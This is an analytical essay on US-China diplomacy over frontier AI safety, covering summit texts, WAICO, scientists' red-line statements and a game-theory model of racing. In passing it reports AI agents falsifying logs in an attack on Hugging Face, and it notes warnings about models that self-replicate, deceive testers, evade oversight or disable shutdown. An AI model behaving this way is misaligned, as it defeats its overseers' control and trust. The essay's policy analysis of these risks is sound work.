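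An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) goes furthest in describing the danger. It cites Anthropic's Mythos model and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It says that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework. Because CICIR specialises in national security, the essay is useful evidence of what Chinese officials are reading, though AI Safety in China cautions that none of these proposals represents government policy.

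Gilad Abiri's November article in Caixin discusses what developers must do before they release a system. Covering this in the dialogue would make the talks matter to companies as well as diplomats, and it fits the exchange on testing that Bessent described. It would also be awkward for both governments, since neither yet has a national requirement to test frontier models before release.

American analysts mostly expect less. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests each side start by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. The Americans and Xiao want much the same thing, at least on the incident channel.

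### Talks and pressure

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two governments can agree on much more at present than they did at the September summit. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which McGuire says complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue can help the two sides understand each other's risks and build some confidence.

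McGuire has long supported strict controls on chip sales to China, and his diagnosis is an argument for narrow talks combined with continued pressure. If Chinese leaders resist limits because they expect to catch up, restricting their computing power might eventually make them more willing to accept limits. In the meantime, an incident channel would not require Washington to give up anything that matters in the competition.

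The administration has followed roughly this approach. Bessent said on 20 November that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip restrictions, which gives the approach some support. Pressure may even have made Xi keener to meet, since Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing badly needed to stop the spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best option.

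Cai replies most directly, arguing that the harder each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. A government that fears falling permanently behind has reason to rush its own models into use and to treat every request for information as spying. Chip controls may also leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests, as some of them told Alvin Graylin. And if Beijing negotiates mainly to get the controls eased, it may offer only statements of support for AI safety in exchange for chips.

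McGuire's approach is strongest for the incident channel, which both countries need even if their relationship worsens. It is less convincing for exchanges on testing, where each side would have to reveal something about its methods while the other was trying to slow it down. Chan sees a different source of American flexibility in Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead, which gives him more room to approve talks. A Chinese breakthrough could reduce that room, regardless of how the risks changed.

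Running the AI dialogue through the trade mechanism also exposes it to trade disputes. In mid-November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, He Lifeng and Bessent will have to manage a trade war as well as the AI dialogue. A separate technical office on each side, with standing permission to exchange warnings, would be more likely to stay open.

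## What do international agreements and scientific dialogues show?

The US and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, two weeks before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. They have since backed several more multilateral texts together, but none is as clear about frontier risk as the declaration.

### Who signed what

In the table, "consensus" means that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote. The EU is not a UN member, so "consensus" in its column refers to its member states. The table counts Google DeepMind as part of Google, an American company.

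| Text | Content on frontier risk | China | US | EU | Britain | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Co-sponsor | Sponsor | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Sino-French statement, May 2024 | General support for safe and reliable AI | Yes | No | France only | No | No | No |
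| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Models that could "evade human oversight" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks stay too high | Zhipu | Nine companies | Mistral | None | None | None |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | No specific danger; "capacity-building" | Sponsor | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
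| Paris statement, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "industry-led voluntary measures" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not established |

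The governments at Bletchley warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that AI must stay under human control and that developing countries needed better representation. Chinese diplomats have made both points at nearly every meeting since.

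Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, writing that severe risks could come from a model that gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evaded oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They also planned to propose common risk thresholds by the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement. Its reasons are unclear, though it probably did not object to the list of dangers, because TC260 listed much the same ones in its first framework four months later.

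The Paris summit produced no thresholds. China, India and the EU signed its general statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, while Britain stayed out partly because it thought the statement did not deal seriously enough with national security. China's signature and Britain's refusal therefore do not show that China cared more about AI safety.

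The United States and China both signed again in New Delhi, this time a declaration whose seven themes include human capital and wider access to AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It required little of its signatories on safety, which made it easier for all of them to sign.

Yao et al. (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, argue that Western governments caused this drift by playing down safety in their international agenda. They cite the Paris and New Delhi summits and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. The summits did shift away from safety, but China signed both declarations and has pressed for more attention to development in the same forums. The new names are also weak evidence, because the British institute has expanded its testing for dangerous capabilities since it dropped "safety" from its title.

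In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's UN resolution on AI. China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring the American resolution. Most of that text concerns development and the digital divide, but one section calls on states to encourage testing, risk management, third-party reporting of misuse and the sharing of risk information. In July the United States supported China's resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions exclude military AI, and neither is binding.

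The Sino-French statement was one of three acts Concordia AI used to support its claim of convergence. It matters mostly as diplomacy, because France was preparing the Paris summit and wanted China there. The two governments placed no obligations on developers in either country, and France was not speaking for the EU.

Between 2023 and 2026, the texts that both the United States and China signed became vaguer about frontier risk, while China's own documents became more specific. Summit declarations are a poor guide to what either country thinks, because they have to suit dozens of governments, many of which have no frontier developer and want computing power more than safety tests.

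### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting terms of reference for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and most of America's allies in favour.

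*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the preliminary report of the panel, which is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence of a danger may get it too late to act. The co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's scientific work.

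The dialogue's first session followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. The White House sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The written submissions made during the preparations are more informative than the speeches. The organisers received over 1,500, and governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. To the extent that governments had converged on a priority, it was expanding their AI capacity. This is weak evidence about China and the United States in particular, because poorer countries greatly outnumber frontier powers at the UN.

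At a private meeting of officials and experts later in July, several participants thought that views of the risks were converging across forums, partly because the major scientific reports covered similar issues, such as biosecurity, labour markets and threats to personal autonomy. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue may be short-lived, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

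### WAICO's aims and members

China has meanwhile built its own institution. In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi was still calling for an AI governance body under the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed what became WAICO, along with an action plan that Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based.

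Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier initiative by Xi, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The arrangement fits awkwardly with an earlier declaration by the leaders of BRICS, the group of emerging economies to which China belongs. The declaration rejected duplication in AI governance and insisted on a central role for the UN.

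The 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia, according to the full list on the Russian news site 360.ru. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes them all as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which the term does not usually cover. The United States, Britain, India and the EU countries are absent. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by mid-August there were 38 signatories.

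The published accounts of the agreement contain little about safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary includes a promise to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three objectives: international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. It lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making products work together and supporting open source. A summary that Kazakhstan's government published before the signing also includes common approaches to safe development, for civilian purposes only. None of these accounts mentions CBRN misuse, loss of control or testing frontier models.

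The omission is surprising because the 2025 action plan was more ambitious. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference, the plan proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI also warned that the plan came from the conference, not the central government, and that no agency was responsible for carrying it out. WAICO could take on that work through its role in technical standards. But according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), when China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, the foreign ministry again put practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South first.

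The organisation was only just starting work at the end of 2026. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force, so the agreement may have taken effect on that date only for Russia. At the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official said that some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also raised military AI, which seems to fall outside the organisation's civilian remit.

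Other Chinese bodies discussed frontier safety more directly at the July conference. The chair's statement backed WAICO and called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). *AI Under Heaven*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the CAC proposed international cooperation on agents, with security governance throughout an agent's life. ASPI thinks the weakness of WAICO's other members helps Beijing because it lets China set the agenda. That seems right for standards and training programmes, but this advantage would be much less useful for frontier safety, where China would need the agreement of countries with frontier developers.

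### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. The table compares the two.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty | Non-binding declaration |
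| Main purpose | Access to AI, capacity-building, common standards | Secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals |
| Signatories | 38 | 24 |
| Major powers | China, Russia | United States, EU, Britain, India |
| Stated safety role | Safe and trustworthy AI as a general aim | None beyond the security of supply chains |

In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI, who include Pax Silica's members. The letter would warn them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's organisation. Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026) quotes its argument that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to The Jerusalem Post, the aim was to deprive China of resources in the race for the most advanced AI. Arise News' *US tells allies to choose between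 Washington and Beijing* reports that an embassy spokesperson, apparently China's, replied that such steps would "only stifle global AI advances".

It is not clear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. Its immediate effect would have been small, because Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups, according to PYMNTS's *US Weighs Banning Nations From Pax Silica*. Kazakhstan also has some bargaining power, because American industry wants its minerals. The threat matters more to countries such as Japan and South Korea, which might otherwise have sent observers to Shanghai or helped write its standards.

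Beijing has taken the opposite approach and invited nearly everyone. Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site, cites a Brussels report that China asked the European Commission to join WAICO even though the EU was already in Pax Silica. In November, Ambassador Xie Feng invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China gives up little by making these invitations, and they make Washington look like the side that excludes others. They would be more convincing if Beijing offered new members a real say in choosing WAICO's leadership or deciding what it works on.

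### Can rival institutions coexist with shared concerns?

Competition between China and the United States has not so far prevented them from cooperating on AI safety. They agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel about two months after WAICO's launch, while each was recruiting for its own coalition. The two coalitions compete mainly over chips, markets and technical standards. Neither tests frontier models or handles incidents, so their rivalry doesn't directly obstruct the work that would reduce frontier risk.

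The closest thing to a Western safety institution is the network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. China is not a member. Kenya belongs to the network and is a founding member of WAICO, so a country can evidently take part in both American-backed safety work and Chinese-led development work. The rule in the State Department's draft letter applies to Pax Silica, and would prevent this only if Washington extended it to the network.

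The rivalry could do real damage to standards. If WAICO's members adopt Chinese tests and America's partners adopt others, one group's results may be of little use to the other, and developers could choose the easier system. In July 2026 CAICT already launched an international initiative on model evaluation, asking organisations around the world to contribute tests and resources. Whether this leads to common tests or a rival set depends largely on who joins, and American laboratories will find it harder to join if that looks disloyal.

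Chinese and US companies have written tests together before. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body associated with the UN, published two standards on testing the security of generative AI. Ant Group employees wrote most of one. People from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu, Tencent and the US standards institute were among those who wrote or reviewed the two standards. One of the standards has five tests for "excessive agency", in which a model does more than its user intended. The standards are narrow and have no legal force, but they give developers more to act on than anything in the New Delhi declaration.

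### What scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments in describing dangers that AI systems should never pose. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought together senior computer scientists, former officials and policy experts since October 2023.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should define red lines and require the shutdown of any system that crosses one |
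| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines on unapproved self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of developers or regulators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness, a framework for safety assurance, and research on verifying other countries' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and research on systems that are safe by design |

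The Venice statement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Concordia AI reports that the signatories in Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They wrote that some systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, whereas earlier statements had treated most of the risks as future ones.

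Concordia AI sees the meeting as a sign of growing consensus among leading experts in China and abroad, but its chief executive took part and signed the statement, so it is not a neutral source. The dialogues also mostly attract scientists who are already worried, so although they show that influential people in China share the concern about extreme risks, they don't show how many of their colleagues do.

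The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents falsified logs, has since put the Beijing red lines to a practical test. It looks like a breach of the lines on cyberattacks and deception. But the scientists had set the cyber line at serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and no one had the authority to decide whether the attack reached it. To work in practice, a red line needs an agreed way to measure whether it has been crossed and someone with the authority to make that judgment.

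The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from American and Chinese universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It concerns research and sets no limits. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The participants also argued that rivals can safely share some of this research, such as methods for evaluating risks and verifying claims, because everyone loses from an accident and a shared test gives no one a competitive advantage. This is true of many tests, but a detailed test of hacking ability can also help a developer make a model better at hacking.

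The International AI Safety Report has the closest ties to governments. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. China's nominee for the first edition was Zeng Yi, who now heads the Beijing AI Safety Institute. Other Chinese scientists, such as Yao, have served as senior advisers. Panel members and senior advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writing team decide the content, so taking part does not commit them or Beijing to every finding. The US government backed the first edition but not the second, so in 2026 China had closer formal ties to the main scientific report on frontier risk than the United States did.

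In May 2024, Concordia AI counted only eight unofficial (Track 1.5 or 2) dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which two focused on frontier safety. Since then, IDAIS has met twice more, and in July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. This was more than a year before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. More meetings do not necessarily mean more influence, since many of the same people attend several of them.

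### From scientific statements to official texts

A claim that scientists influenced an official text needs evidence that their statement came first and that the officials acknowledged it. The report Bengio led clearly meets both conditions. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, his team published an interim version days before the Seoul summit, and the ministers there welcomed it in their statement. China supported commissioning the report at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul statement, in which the ministers used the report's results.

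The evidence that IDAIS influenced Chinese officials is suggestive at best. Its participants called for red lines at a meeting in England in October 2023, and three months later Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. Li may have picked up the idea from scientists, but Chinese officials had long used "red lines" for limits on building over farmland and damaging ecosystems, so the term could also have come from domestic policy.

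China's 2025 action plan resembles the Venice statement more closely in its proposals for emergency response and mutually recognised tests. The plan came out ten months after the statement, so the statement could have influenced it, but the plan contains no known acknowledgement of this. The Shanghai statement also anticipated TC260's 2026 warning about models that deceive people and resist control. But TC260 drew on industry reports that its drafters could have read even if the scientists had never met.

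Personal connections are the more likely route to influence. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab signed the Shanghai statement, and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Zheng Nanning, an academician who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that self-improving AI could exceed human control. During the same visit to China, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. The official accounts do not include the specific risks they discussed, so even these contacts are stronger evidence that scientists have access to officials than that they influence policy.

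In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates such as Hinton, asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. No such agreement was known as of early December.

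## Do the powers mean the same thing by safety?

A treaty on AI red lines would need a Chinese text, which would use the word *anquan* for "safety". For the Communist Party, *anquan* also covers the security of its own rule. China and another government could therefore sign the same sentence on AI safety but understand it differently, with the other government taking it to be about machines escaping human control and China taking it to be partly about the Party's political control of citizens.

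### Party rule and human control

Alex Colville argues in an article for the China Media Project that this is already happening. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to red-team their models also contributed to the 2025 standard on generative AI, which puts violations of core socialist values first. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so Colville thinks the companies knew what kind of red-teaming officials had in mind.

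Colville also looked at sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard. The questions treat human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. This was a small test, but the answers were consistent with the standard.

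Exported models can keep these limits. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. Some safety researchers consider it a catastrophic risk in itself when AI helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion. By their definition, the Chinese tests make a model more dangerous in this respect. The two aims conflict here, and a better translation would not reconcile them.

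Loss of control is a different problem from political content. TC260's 2024 passage describes an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. A chatbot could do this even if it answered every political question correctly, and recommending Uyghur exchange programmes, which would fail the political test, would bring it no closer to copying itself. Blocking keywords can limit political content, but it does not stop a program from taking over servers. In TC260's passage, *anquan* must mean something close to what an American laboratory means by safety. CNA quotes a later commentary on the CAC's website that refers to "AI breaking loose".

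In China's one-party state, many officials probably take "human control" to mean Party control. That gives Beijing more reason to fear an AI escaping its developer, because the AI would also escape the Party. The harder problem is that some of the same tools, such as training a model to obey and monitoring its behaviour, serve both censorship and human control.

Other official statements mix the meanings of *anquan* in ways that are hard to separate. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, said AI misuse could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Negotiators could avoid much of this ambiguity by describing the behaviour they want to prevent, such as a model disabling its own shutdown script, instead of relying on the word *anquan*.

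### What Washington's critics say about Beijing

Governments can also agree on a danger but use talks about it to pursue other goals. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire accuses Beijing of treating safety dialogues as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, so he is well informed about the meeting but was also on one side of the argument. China's account supports his claim about the complaint. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and he expects Beijing to see limits on AI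 the same way.

One meeting in 2024 is limited evidence of Beijing's motives. A government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would probably still ask for chips if the other side controlled the supply. The hope of looser chip restrictions also can't easily explain why TC260 warns Chinese companies, in Chinese, about models that deceive their testers. And Xi met Trump in Shenzhen despite the new chip restrictions, although the trade truce gave him other reasons to do so. McGuire's charge would be much stronger if he had an example of Beijing offering a specific safety measure and withdrawing it when it did not get chips, but he gives none.

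### What Beijing says about the slowdown appeals

The Chinese accusation concerns *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents will do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

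Amodei's plan would let training continue. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, though Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

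The China Daily editorial called his appeal, and Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's support for it, a "coordinated play". It accused the three men of wanting to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

The accusation about China is largely correct, and Amodei is open about it. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also writes that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. In May, Anthropic had argued in a paper on AI in 2028 that democracies must lead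 and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates rule-making, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a critical article in China's state press.

The accusation about domestic policy is weaker. American technology companies have used competition with China as a lobbying argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. But Zuckerberg was arguing for less regulation, while Amodei wants governments to force his competitors to accept evaluators. Such a rule could still favour Anthropic, which has already decided to comply.

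Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Saying that a technology might take over the internet advertises its power, though it could also frighten investors and bring in regulators. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, even if Amodei is sincere.

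Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes the best Chinese point when it observes that the companies whose executives are calling for a slowdown are still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to go public. Calling for a slowdown takes little sacrifice if the company doesn't slow down itself. The claim that the calls were "coordinated" has less support, because quick public agreement among three rivals does not show that they planned it.

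American hawks attacked the same essay from the opposite position. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins".

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the essay fearmongering. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he did not address whether AI was speeding up its own development or whether outside evaluators would help. TC260 published its own warning about self-improving AI the same day, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* notes. It seems inconsistent to dismiss the American essay's warning as fearmongering when a Chinese framework contains a similar one.

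ETV Bharat reports that in his softer answer a day later, Guo also said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should play the main role. This position is reasonable, but it also suits Beijing, which has many more supporters at the UN than in a group of democracies.

The more consistent Chinese complaint is about who writes the rules. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes Yuyuantantian, a Chinese state-linked account, as saying that American "control" would make China "accept an order partly defined by American companies". That is a fair objection to a plan in which democracies could settle the standards first, but it leaves open whether the danger is real.

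### Why governments that fear the same danger may still race

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A simple game shows why this is difficult even if both governments are sincere.

In the table, each country either restrains its AI development or races. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

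| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but a country that restrains itself while the other races gets nothing. Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the probability that China will restrain itself. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If *p* is one-half, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so Washington races. Beijing makes the same calculation, so both countries race and each gets 2 instead of 4.

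If inspectors can detect cheating early, the country that kept its word can start racing again before it falls far behind, so its result improves from 0 to 1. The cheat gets only a short lead, so its result falls from 3 to 2. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, while racing is worth 2 whatever the other side does. The probability needed to justify restraint drops to one-third. At even odds, restraint is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 2, so both countries restrain themselves even though they trust each other no more than before.

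The outcome depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 5 instead of 3, a government would race even if it were certain that the other side would not. Reassurance would then be useless, and only checks that removed most of the advantage of cheating would help. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a high value. Chinese experts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) imply a low one when they argue that no winner can escape AI's risks.

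Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also doubts that the prize is so large, because a better model does not by itself produce the factories, minerals and energy needed for a fleet of drones. He warns that a huge American lead might make Beijing think it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring it.

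The real choice is also less stark than the one in the table. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more. Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire estimated that lead at eight months. If he was right, American companies could have slowed down somewhat without falling behind. China had no lead to give up, and equal restraint would have kept it in second place. Beijing might therefore want something extra in return for slowing down, most obviously chips.

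Verification is the weak point of any such deal. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, the key to verification and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's staff. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to give METR free access to its offices, and Anthropic would probably not welcome a team from CAICT. CNA notes that China has not proposed embedded monitors and relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

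McGuire says an agreement to limit China's AI would be impossible to verify. Others treat verification as a technical problem. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". They also want it to extend its lead, which would increase its leverage but probably make Beijing more suspicious. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) reviews methods that one country could use alone and methods that would need cooperation. The example above suggests that inspectors could miss some violations as long as they work quickly enough that cheating gains a country little.

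### Do Chinese and American experts agree?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Some good evidence supports the claim that they largely agree. Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed the same red lines, and Amodei and TC260 warned about self-improving AI within two days of each other, while their countries' media were trading insults.

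But joint statements mostly attract scientists who were already worried, and Alvin Graylin found much less concern inside Chinese laboratories. That may be changing. In a December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

The second half of Tse's claim matters because priorities decide what people work on. Two experts could list the same risks but rank them differently, and so give their governments quite different advice. CAICT's 2025 ranking put loss of control of highly general AI below data leaks from chatbots, while Amodei puts loss of control among the main reasons to slow a whole industry.

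Americans also disagree among themselves. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while Trump has compared such warnings to a "global warming scam". Altman names two great dangers, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company (Kumari, 2026, *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*). Chinese experts could probably discuss a company having too much power quite freely, but could hardly discuss one person having it.

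Surveys could settle some of this, but only if they cover more than one country. In an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, which josefely quotes, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. Majorities in every party and age group said "too fast". But the poll was of the American public, whereas Tse was talking about experts in two countries. People may also want slower development because of jobs or electricity use, which have little to do with frontier risk.

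A proper test would be to survey Chinese and American researchers who publish at the same conferences, whether or not they attend safety dialogues. Both groups would answer the same questions, saying separately how likely each danger is, how bad it would be and how much effort it deserves. The Chinese version should describe events without using the word *anquan*. Answers should be anonymous, since Chinese researchers may not want to contradict official policy and some Americans own shares in the companies they would be judging. If Tse is right, the two groups will give similar probabilities but different priorities. If the probabilities also differ, the agreement is probably limited to a small circle of people who know each other.

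### Cheap words and costly conduct

Without such surveys, outsiders have to judge sincerity from what governments and companies say and do. They can do this by asking how likely an actor would be to say or do the same thing if it did not fear the danger.

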